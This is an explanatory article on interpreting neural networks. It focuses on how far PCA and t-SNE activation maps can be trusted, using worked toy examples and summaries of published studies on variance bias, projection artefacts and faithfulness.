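# Interpreting Neural Networks After Training or by Design, and How Far Projection Maps Can Be Trusted

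## What it means to interpret a network after training or by design

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function gives good answers on example data. Because the procedure scores only the answers, a trained network can sort photographs or write paragraphs while nobody, including its designers, can say how the weights produce the result. Interpretability is the attempt to describe that computation in terms people understand. Researchers either analyse a network that was trained without regard to the analysis (post hoc interpretability) or build the network so that part of its computation is readable from the start (intrinsic interpretability).

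A popular way to interpret a network after training is to draw a map of its internal activations. A researcher runs thousands of inputs through the network, records the activations, projects them into two dimensions and examines the resulting plot.

### Layers and activations

A network computes in layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves the others alone. In the notation of *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), a paper on the structure of internal representations, layer *l* computes

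$$a^{(l)}(x) = \sigma^{(l)}\left(W^{(l)}a^{(l-1)}(x) + b^{(l)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the input (and $a^{(0)}(x) = x$), $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights, $b^{(l)}$ the biases, and $\sigma^{(l)}$ is the nonlinear function. The vector $a^{(l)}(x)$, one number per unit, is the activation of that layer for that input. Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of their layers produces one such vector for every token.

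A toy spam filter takes as input the number of links (L) and exclamation marks (E) in an email. Its one hidden layer has three units, which apply ReLU to L + E − 1 (unit 1), L − E (unit 2), and 2E − L (unit 3). The spam score is the sum of the outputs of units 1 and 2, and the weight from unit 3 to the score is zero.

| Email | Links | Exclamation marks | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Spam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
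| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The three unit columns form the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation as this matrix. More loosely, the representation is the pattern of activations by which the network encodes information about its inputs. In a large network the matrix may have thousands of columns, and the number of rows depends on how many inputs the researcher uses.

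Each row is also a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and a map starts from these points. The order of the units is arbitrary, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, and shuffling the columns or rotating the whole cloud of points leaves every distance between rows unchanged. In the toy example, A is about 3.3 from C, and B is exactly 3 from C.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

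Besides maps, three other tools for looking inside a network come up constantly.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, describe collecting examples that vary in the property, running them through the network to get activations, and training the classifier on those activations. The classifier is often plain logistic regression, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). On the three emails above, a probe for "two or more exclamation marks" would succeed from unit 3 alone, although the spam score does not depend on unit 3. A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the network uses it, a long-standing criticism that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) repeat in *Scaling Inherently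 Interpretable Language Models*.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem, which is that single units often respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each item stands for one recognisable thing. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that the rewriting is approximate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats the dictionary items as candidates that still need a causal test.

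Researchers can run that test with interventions, in which they change an activation while the network runs and observe the output. Ablation removes a unit's contribution, often by setting it to zero. Patching replaces an activation with its value from another run, and steering pushes it in a chosen direction. Räuker and colleagues reason that if a unit in an image classifier detects dogs, removing it should make the classifier worse at recognizing dogs. In the spam filter, zeroing unit 2 cuts the score of email A from 5 to 2, and zeroing unit 3 doesn't change any email's score.

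### Lipton's taxonomy

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He sorted the meanings into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which covers whatever else one can learn from an existing model, often without learning precisely how it works.

Lipton splits transparency into three kinds. One of them, *simulatability*, applies to the model as a whole and requires that a person could take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The toy filter meets this standard, and so would a small decision tree. But Lipton argues that size matters more than type, so a deep tree or a linear model with a vast number of inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. This challenges the view that trees and linear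 models are inherently interpretable.

*Decomposability* means that each part of a model, including every input, weight and calculation, has an intuitive meaning, like a tree node labelled "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". These meanings can be fragile. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk in a linear model may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

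*Algorithmic transparency* applies to training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Deep networks had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. He adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

Lipton's post hoc group includes verbal explanations, visualisations, local explanations of single predictions, and explanations by example. Visualisations include pictures of a network's representations made with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together in two dimensions. Explanation by example can use the same activation matrix without a picture, by listing the inputs whose rows lie nearest to that of a given input. Lipton considers it an advantage of all these methods that they work on opaque models "without sacrificing predictive performance".

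He calls the division "not absolute" because some analyses of finished models try to find out what particular parameters do, which is a transparency aim. He also warns that post hoc explanations can mislead, especially when someone tunes them to satisfy an audience. He compares this to hiring and college admissions, where plausible but false explanations citing "leadership" or "originality" have often hidden racial or gender discrimination.

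Later writers make the distinction differently. Räuker and colleagues classify methods by whether they are applied during training or after it. Gao and colleagues call a method intrinsic if its readable parts lie on the path of computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. By that test a map of activations is post hoc, since the network does not use the map in its computation. But Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, count principal component analysis (PCA), the oldest of the common projection methods, among the approaches by design. They also include sparse autoencoders, though they note that these are especially useful post hoc on language models. A physicist can make PCA the first stage of a model, and an interpretability researcher can apply it to a network that never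 contained it, so the label depends on how the algorithm is used.

A network designed to be interpretable can still be partly opaque. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, treats interpretability as a spectrum. For example, designers may give a model a layer of named concepts (a concept bottleneck) but leave everything before it opaque.

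### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an interpretation describes the model's computation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. They worry most about interpretations that are plausible but not faithful. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

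Jacovi and Goldberg also invent a system to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful at all. It highlights words in a text to justify a model's answers, choosing random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users who trust the sensible-looking highlights will make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human opinions of an explanation. They hold "inherently interpretable" models to the same standard, because somebody still has to verify that the description is true. They also want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as all or nothing. An interpretation simplifies, so it will be wrong somewhere, and the practical question is for which models, tasks and inputs it is good enough.

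Measuring the degree is harder than defining it because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare it with the explanation. Researchers use proxies instead. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions, their conclusions can change with the task and the model, and their validity remains an open problem.

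Madsen and colleagues offer one of the more testable versions. An explanation that credits parts of a network with parts of an output implies a forecast of what will happen when someone changes those parts. Write $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ for the forecast change in the score of output $y$ and $\Delta\ell_y$ for the change that actually follows. The explanation agrees with the model, within a tolerance $\xi$, if

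$$|\Delta\ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$$

They also require that training prepare the network for the altered state. Otherwise, the result reflects how the network extrapolates to a state that did not occur in training. Suppose someone explained email B's spam score by its high value on unit 3. That explanation predicts that the score will fall when unit 3 is set to zero. The score stays at 1, so the explanation fails.

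### Three questions about a map

Any three points lie in a plane, so one can draw emails A, B and C on paper with every distance exact. In the drawing, B is nearly as far from C as A is. But B and C get the same score, because they differ only along a unit that the score does not depend on. A reader of this accurate drawing might well conclude, wrongly, that the filter distinguishes B from C almost as sharply as it distinguishes A from C. The example separates three questions that discussions of maps often treat as one.

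To check whether a map is true to the activations, one compares distances or neighbours on the map with those in the activation matrix, without running the network again. A flat map can exactly preserve the distances between three points. With thousands of points in a space of thousands of dimensions, it generally cannot preserve all the distances, and each projection method gives up something different.

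However carefully it is made, a projection map of a layer's activations cannot show whether those activations matter to the network's output. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) splits a network at a chosen layer into two functions, one from the input to the activations and one from the activations to the output. A map of that layer draws only on the first function. Learning what the second function does with the differences on the map requires intervening on the activations and running it. Klabunde and colleagues note that two networks can behave alike on the same inputs and still have dissimilar representations, so a striking difference inside a network need not affect its behavior.

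Only studies of people can show whether viewers read the map correctly. A viewer can misread an accurate map of activations that the network uses, for instance by giving a cluster the wrong name. Madsen and colleagues draw a similar distinction for models with built-in concepts, between two kinds of faithfulness that can each hold without the other. Causal faithfulness means that an explanation gets a variable's role in the output right, while semantic faithfulness requires, among other things, that the human description of the variable match what the variable encodes.

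Faithfulness, as defined above, mostly concerns the middle question. A map with no distortion can still support an unfaithful account of the network, as the emails show.

### Two claims about interpreting after training

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as two camps with opposed beliefs. Andreas Madsen is also an author of the 2026 paper on language models. The dispute has produced two claims about post hoc methods.

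One claim is that post hoc interpretations are inferior. The strongest version, which the 2024 paper attributes to the intrinsic camp and to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in particular, is that only models designed to be explained can be explained. The 2026 paper, from the company Guide Labs, makes the more measured claim that post hoc methods can succeed in principle, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they will, because it doesn't require the structure they are meant to recover. The post hoc camp believes that people can explain opaque models too, though it may be very hard.

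The other claim is that interpreting a network after training leaves the designer free to use any architecture, meaning any arrangement of layers and connections. According to the 2024 paper, post hoc methods are developed independently of the model's architecture and usually require little of the model, for example that it be differentiable or take tokens as input. A company can therefore choose the most capable general-purpose model available and consider interpretability afterwards, which the same paper says much of industry prefers to do.

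A person could accept both claims and see the choice as a trade-off between better explanations and the freedom to use any architecture. The intrinsic camp rejects this view. They argue that if no faithful explanation of an opaque model is possible, a method that applies to every architecture is useless for all of them.

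## What principal component analysis shows and hides

Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the activations onto the plane that keeps as much of their variance as possible. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so PCA favors directions along which activations differ widely between inputs over those along which they differ slightly, regardless of what the network does with either.

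### The algorithm

PCA starts from the activation matrix $A$, here with $n$ inputs and $d$ units.

1. Subtract each column's mean from that column, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin. Call the result $X$.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{n}X^\top X$. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries measure how pairs of units rise and fall together.
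3. Find the eigenvectors of $C$, which are the directions $v_k$ that satisfy $Cv_k = \lambda_k v_k$. Scale them to length one and sort them by eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, largest first. These are the principal components, and they are perpendicular to one another.
4. Project the data. The vector $z_k = Xv_k$ holds the coordinate of every input along component $k$, and a plot of $z_1$ against $z_2$ is the map.
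5. Report $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$, the share of the variance that component $k$ explains.

Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, define the first principal component as the direction of greatest variance, and each later one as the direction that captures the most remaining variance while staying perpendicular to the earlier ones. The variance along a unit-length direction $v$ is $v^\top C v$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the data. This is largest when $v$ is the eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue, so that eigenvector is the first component.

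For any number of dimensions $k$, PCA finds a flat $k$-dimensional surface such that no other lies closer to the data, measured by the sum of squared distances from the points to the surface. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The squared length of a centred row equals the squared length of its projection onto the surface plus the squared distance between the row and its projection. The total is fixed, so the surface that keeps the most variance also leaves the smallest error. Course notes from SOCR, a statistics resource at the University of Michigan, include an exercise in deriving PCA both ways and proving that the answers agree.

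PCA also guarantees that two inputs are at least as far apart in the activations as they are on the map, because dropping dimensions can shrink the distance between two points but never increase it. Inputs that are close together on the map may still be far apart along a direction that the map omits.

Neither guarantee concerns the network's output. In the toy spam filter from the previous section, unit 3 accounts for 57% of the variance across the three emails and has the heaviest weight in the first component, but the spam score does not depend on it. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the top components are the best directions for preserving a network's predictions only under strict conditions, including that the rest of the network is linear. Without those conditions, the directions that best reconstruct a layer may not be the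 ones that best preserve the network's predictions. The paper also notes that PCA does nothing to give its components meanings that a person could name.

### A feature that disappears from the map

Suppose a layer has two units, and each encodes a different yes/no feature of the input. Unit 1 outputs 0 for no and 6 for yes, and unit 2 outputs 0 for no and 2 for yes. The features are independent, and each is "yes" half the time, so the four combinations of features occur equally often.

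| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | (−3, −1) |
| no | yes | 0 | 2 | (−3, 1) |
| yes | no | 6 | 0 | (3, −1) |
| yes | yes | 6 | 2 | (3, 1) |

The variance of unit 1 is $3^2 = 9$ and that of unit 2 is $1^2 = 1$. The units are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the components are simply the two units. The first explains 90% of the variance. A researcher who keeps only that component sees two clusters, one for each value of feature 1, and has no way to tell that feature 2 exists.

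A linear readout of the full layer recovers both features without error by checking whether unit 1 exceeds 3 and whether unit 2 exceeds 1. The next layer of the network can do the same. It can also give unit 2 three times the weight of unit 1, so that the two features move the output equally (a later section discusses this kind of rescaling).

With only two units, a two-dimensional map shows everything. If we add a third unit that encodes another independent feature as 0 or 6, the total variance rises to 19, and the two large features account for 18 of that. The standard two-dimensional map then shows four distinct clusters, and its caption can correctly state that it explains 95% of the variance. The map leaves out feature 2, which accounts for the other 5%, so each cluster is an even mixture of that feature's two values.

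### An easy feature and a hard one

The sizes in that example are arbitrary. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tests whether training gives equally useful features roughly equal variance, using networks whose correct computation the researchers knew in advance.

In the simplest experiment, the input is a list of 32 zeros and ones, and a four-layer network has to produce two answers. The easy answer is a copy of one input, and the hard one is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd or even. The remaining 27 inputs are noise. After training, the network gets both answers right every time on examples it has not seen.

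The researchers then measured how strongly the last layer before the outputs represents each feature. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the activations $\phi(I)$ from the feature's value $f(I)$ alone, and computed

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert W_f f(I_i) - \phi(I_i) \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \phi(I_i) \rVert^2}$$

where $W_f$ holds the regression weights and $\phi$ has its mean subtracted. In the two-unit example this measure would be 0.9 for feature 1 and 0.1 for feature 2. In the trained network the gap is about as wide: Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, put the easy feature at over 50% of the variance and the hard one at around 5%.

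On a map of the first two components, the inputs form two clusters that match the easy feature exactly, with the hard feature scattered through both. Someone who saw only this map might conclude that the network does something very simple. When the researchers kept only the top two components of the activations, the network still got the easy answer right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. Beating chance on the hard one took at least four components. Dropping the top components instead had the opposite effect. Training the network on more easy features pushed the hard one into later and later components.

 

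The researchers confirmed by intervention that the network uses both features. For each feature, they took the difference between the activation patterns that the regression predicts when the feature is present and when it is absent. Adding or subtracting a multiple of that difference flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test input without changing its answer about the other, except at extremely large multiples for the hard feature. The hard feature needed a smaller change to flip, as one would expect if its two values lie closer together.

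Lampinen and colleagues trace the imbalance to two main causes. The first is learning order, since networks learn simple features sooner and whatever a network learns first tends to keep more of the variance. A linear readout can recover the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy even before training starts. To separate order from difficulty, the researchers trained some networks to master the hard feature before adding the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

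The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that produce different internal codes. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y is true" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". The intermediate steps discard different information, so no transformation turns one code fully into the other. By contrast, all the natural codes for a copied input are linearly equivalent. A nonlinear feature's variance can therefore spread over many directions, and a regression on the feature's final value misses most of them.

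The researchers gave every possible pattern of the hard feature's inputs its own label and regressed the activations on those labels to capture the missing part. Any function of those inputs is linear in the labels, so the regression picks up intermediate steps too. With this change alone, a large gap remained when the network learned both features together. The gap disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature came out slightly ahead.

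Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a yes/no value that is "yes" 10% of the time has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for an even split. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, features that the network outputs earlier tend to take up more variance than those it outputs later.

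The most strongly represented feature isn't always the easiest to learn. Some image networks with shortcut connections between layers (ResNets) represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units, produced a slight preference for the harder feature when combined with the Adam optimiser. A reader can't easily correct for the imbalance, because its direction depends on details that a map doesn't display.

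One can object to calling any of this a bias. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues accept that the differences in variance correspond to real differences in how the network computes the two features. That seems right, but a reader who treats variance as a measure of importance, when it reflects how the network stores a feature, will still overlook the hard one. The problem also affects sparse autoencoders. As the 2024 paper points out, they learn by minimising squared reconstruction error, which also rewards them for capturing high-variance features first.

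*Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) suggests that variance is an unreliable guide to usefulness outside toy tasks too. The study took the activations of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on small photographs in ten categories, kept varying numbers of principal components, and trained simple classifiers on them. In the second half of the network, the components needed for 90% of the classification accuracy held only 20% to 40% of the variance, so most of the variance contributed little to telling the categories apart. In the intermediate layers, however, some low-variance components improved one of the classifiers.

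### Comparing two networks

The same imbalance distorts comparisons between networks. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a common method, a researcher computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists of distances. This avoids matching units between the networks, but large features dominate the distances just as they dominate the variance.

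We can calculate the effect by comparing the two-unit layer with a layer that has only unit 1 and a layer that has only unit 2. Over the six pairs of distinct inputs, distances in the two-unit layer correlate at 0.998 with distances in the unit 1 layer and at −0.44 with distances in the unit 2 layer. By this measure, the two-unit layer is nearly identical to a layer that has lost feature 2 and unlike a layer that shares feature 2 with it.

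Lampinen and colleagues compared networks that compute both an easy and a hard feature with networks that compute only one of them. The two-feature networks looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only ones. Networks trained on several hard tasks even looked more like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs than like other networks trained on exactly the same hard tasks.

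Neuroscientists use such comparisons to judge how closely an artificial network resembles a brain. *Representation biases* suggests that the imbalance might help explain why very different architectures match brain recordings about equally well, since the simplest features could dominate all of them. This is speculative, because nobody yet knows whether brains favour simple features in the same way.

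### Curves that come from the method

PCA can also produce striking shapes from data with nothing of interest in them. The clearest case is a random walk, in which each position equals the previous one plus a random step:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk when the number of dimensions is much larger than the number of steps, $n$. They did this because researchers who recorded a network's weights throughout training and plotted the path with PCA had noticed that the first two components held most of the variance.

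In a space with that many dimensions, independent random steps are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. The dot product of two positions $x_s$ and $x_t$ is then proportional to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of $s$ and $t$. PCA coordinates depend only on these dot products, so every such walk gives nearly the same picture, whatever the directions of its steps.

For long walks, the eigenvalues of the centred matrix of dot products are

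$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \cos\left(\frac{\pi k}{n}\right)\right]^{-1} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

Each component's share is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of them all. Since $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6}$, the share of component $k$ is

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first component therefore explains about 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first two together explain 76%, even though the path moved through thousands of dimensions with no preferred direction.

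The plotted path is also smooth. The position along component $k$ at step $t$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, so the first coordinate traces half a wave and the second a full one. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Other pairs give other Lissajous curves, the looping figures made by plotting two oscillations against each other. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the result matched the predicted curves very closely.

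They also examined real training runs of a linear model and a large image network, and found variance shares like those of a random walk with drift. The first component picks up the direction of the drift, while the later components behave as they would for a plain random walk. A smooth arc in such a plot isn't evidence that training was orderly, since an aimless process would produce one too, but it doesn't prove that training was aimless either.

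Neuroscientists have encountered a related artefact. In 2023 Maxwell Shinn described "phantom oscillations", wave-shaped components that PCA extracts from data containing no oscillation. According to Dyer and Kording, they appear when signals are smooth in time or space, or when the data contain shifted copies of the same signal.

In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) generates one jagged signal from 50 random values, makes 1,000 copies, and shifts each by a random amount, wrapping the end around to the start. PCA on the copies yields sine and cosine waves, even though the original values were random. The waves come from the symmetry of the shifts. If every shift is equally likely, the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them, and the eigenvectors of any matrix with that wrap-around pattern are waves.

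*Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (2024) derives a similar result for physical models that look statistically the same from every position. With enough data, each eigenvalue approximates the average strength of one wave frequency. So although the wave shapes come from the symmetry, the eigenvalues can still carry information about the system. Whether PCA can locate a phase transition, for example, depends on whether those strengths track the quantity that changes at the transition.

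*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) examines a network that learned to predict properties of atomic nuclei. Its PCA map of the network's internal vectors for proton numbers shows periodic structure and a split between even and odd numbers. The paper notes that phantom oscillations typically give each component its own frequency, with slower waves explaining more variance. An even-odd split is the fastest alternation possible on whole numbers, yet it is visible in the first two components, where phantom oscillations would be slowest. This is decent evidence that the network learned the split, but other curves on the map could still be phantoms.

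PCA computes its components from the covariance matrix alone, so datasets with the same covariance get the same components, even if they differ in other ways. Dyer and Kording illustrate this limitation with three datasets that have identical principal components: a single oval cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and points that trace a dinosaur.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

If a few principal components contain what a network uses, replacing the full activations with those components should leave its behaviour unchanged. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this on small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* and found that whether behaviour changed depended on the data.

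The main task was bracket matching. The network was trained on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and had to predict which bracket should close next. It had two layers, each with one attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to, and it gives the most weight to the token whose key has the largest dot product with the query.

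The researchers collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and applied singular value decomposition, which is PCA without the centring. Colouring the resulting map by nesting depth suggested a simple algorithm in which the first layer computes the depth and the second uses it to find the most recent unmatched bracket. They then ran the network with its second-layer keys and queries reduced to their leading directions.

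The simplified network needed only four dimensions to make nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from it. A version with eight dimensions failed at nesting depths of 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, where the original often succeeded. The leading directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and to miss finer distinctions that are rarely needed for familiar strings.

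A simplification can also lead people to overestimate the original network. When the researchers made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token, the simplified network matched the original on unfamiliar arrangements but slightly outperformed it on deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on somewhat larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was widest on exact tasks, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one head that appeared to handle copying reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java caused no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

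The choice of inputs may explain part of the gap. PCA finds the directions along which a particular sample varies, so adding unfamiliar examples to the sample might narrow the gap. But Friedman and colleagues suspect that the weakly represented features described above also contribute. These features could matter mainly on difficult inputs, and more data would not necessarily recover them. They caution that their models were small and that they simplified one component at a time. The experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be in a big language model, but it does show that agreement on familiar data doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere.

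### Components against single neurons

Despite these failures, PCA can be a better choice than looking at units one by one. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, and PCA did better on each of their measures.

To account for 80% of the variance in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, a researcher could study 42 principal components or the 2,782 neurons with the highest variance. Studying the components saves effort, but this comparison is bound to favor PCA, which by definition captures the most variance in the fewest directions.

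The ablation test is more informative because it measures effects on the network's output. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced AlexNet's accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. This comparison also favors components, since removing one takes out more variance than removing a neuron, but the result still shows that AlexNet's accuracy depends on the top components.

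Dey and colleagues also tested whether people could make sense of the components. For each component or neuron, 22 participants saw two rows of images, one ordered along that direction and one shuffled, and had to pick the row with a coherent progression. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer, and the advantage was especially large in three layers. The task measures whether people can see a gradual change, not whether they can correctly name what is changing or whether the network uses it.

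In an earlier study of the same network, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) rotated the axes of an AlexNet layer at random and compensated in the next layer so that the network's output stayed the same. The rotated directions were significantly less interpretable than the original neurons. This is compatible with neurons being less interpretable than principal components, which are fitted to the data rather than chosen at random.

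Principal components also aren't necessarily the best axes. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), several of the same researchers built a bank of 28 stripe detectors that varied only in the spacing of the stripes, their angle, and the order of light and dark. PCA recovered the spacing and the order but missed the angle, even with six components. Independent component analysis, a related method that doesn't force its directions to be perpendicular, recovered all three. The researchers suggest that the perpendicularity requirement may have caused PCA to miss the angle, though they identified the factors by looking at generated images and acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

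## How t-SNE and UMAP turn activations into a map

t-SNE and UMAP start from a rough layout of the inputs as points on a map, then adjust each point's two coordinates until inputs with similar activations sit close together. PCA instead calculates each input's position with a fixed formula.

The three-unit layer from the previous section shows why someone might prefer this. Its PCA map had four clusters and hid feature 2. Suppose we run 800 inputs through the layer, 100 for each of the eight combinations of features, with a little noise in every unit. Each input's nearest neighbours then share its combination, so a method that keeps neighbours together will draw eight clusters, and feature 2 becomes visible. But the map won't show that feature 2 separates its clusters by 2 units while the other features separate theirs by 6.

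### From distances to affinities

t-SNE first turns the distances between activations into probabilities. In the notation of van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, the affinity of input $j$ to input $i$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of input $i$. This is the chance of drawing $j$ if we pick a neighbour for $i$ at random, with odds that follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on $x_i$. The bandwidth $\sigma_i$ is the width of the curve. With a bandwidth of 1, a neighbour at distance 1 gets a weight of $e^{-1/2}$ and one at distance 3 gets $e^{-9/2}$. The ratio is $e^4$, or about 55 to 1.

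The user doesn't choose the bandwidths directly. They choose one number, the perplexity, and the program searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives each point that perplexity:

$$\text{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

If $k$ neighbours are equally likely and all other points have probability zero, the perplexity is $k$, so it works as a smooth count of neighbours. A point with only the two neighbours above would have a perplexity of 1.09, because nearly all the probability falls on one of them. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range.

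Each point therefore has its own bandwidth, narrow in crowded regions and wide in sparse ones. If we double every distance from a point, the search doubles $\sigma_i$ and every affinity stays the same. This step removes most of the information about how spread out a region is, before t-SNE places any points on the map.

The program then averages the two directions, with $n$ the number of inputs:

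$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

The averaging ensures that an outlier's position on the map affects the result. With a single bandwidth for the whole dataset, an input far from all the others would have a tiny affinity with each of them, so its position would hardly matter. Because each point's $p_{j|i}$ add up to one, its $p_{ij}$ add up to at least $1/(2n)$ after averaging.

### Why distances stretch

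A plane doesn't have enough room to reproduce these relationships. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, but in a plane only three can. Doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions, whereas doubling a disc's radius multiplies its area by 4. A point can therefore have far more points at a moderate distance from it than a map can fit at that distance. SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, used a Gaussian on the map as well. According to van der Maaten and Hinton, the moderately distant points ended up too far out, and the many small attractions that this created crushed the map towards its centre.

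Their remedy was to measure closeness on the map with a curve that has a heavier tail, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom. With $y_i$ for the map position of input $i$,

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq l} w_{kl}}$$

t-SNE tries to make the $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$. Take the two neighbours at distances 1 and 3 again, and place the near one at distance 1 on the map, where $w = 1/2$. To match the ratio of 55 to 1, the far one needs $w \approx 1/109$, which puts it at a distance of about 10.4. A threefold distance has become a tenfold one. The same calculation for other distances gives:

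| Distance between activations | Matching distance on the map |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 60 |

With a Gaussian of bandwidth 1 on the map, the two columns would be identical. The stretch occurs wherever the near point is placed, because the point at distance 3 must be at least $e^2$, or 7.4, times as far out as the near one. However, this calculation uses only one pair of affinities and leaves out the pull of all the other points, so a real map won't follow the table. At distance 4, the affinity is so small that the other points will mostly determine where the far one goes.

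### Attraction, repulsion and the cost of a mistake

t-SNE measures the mismatch between affinities and map with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

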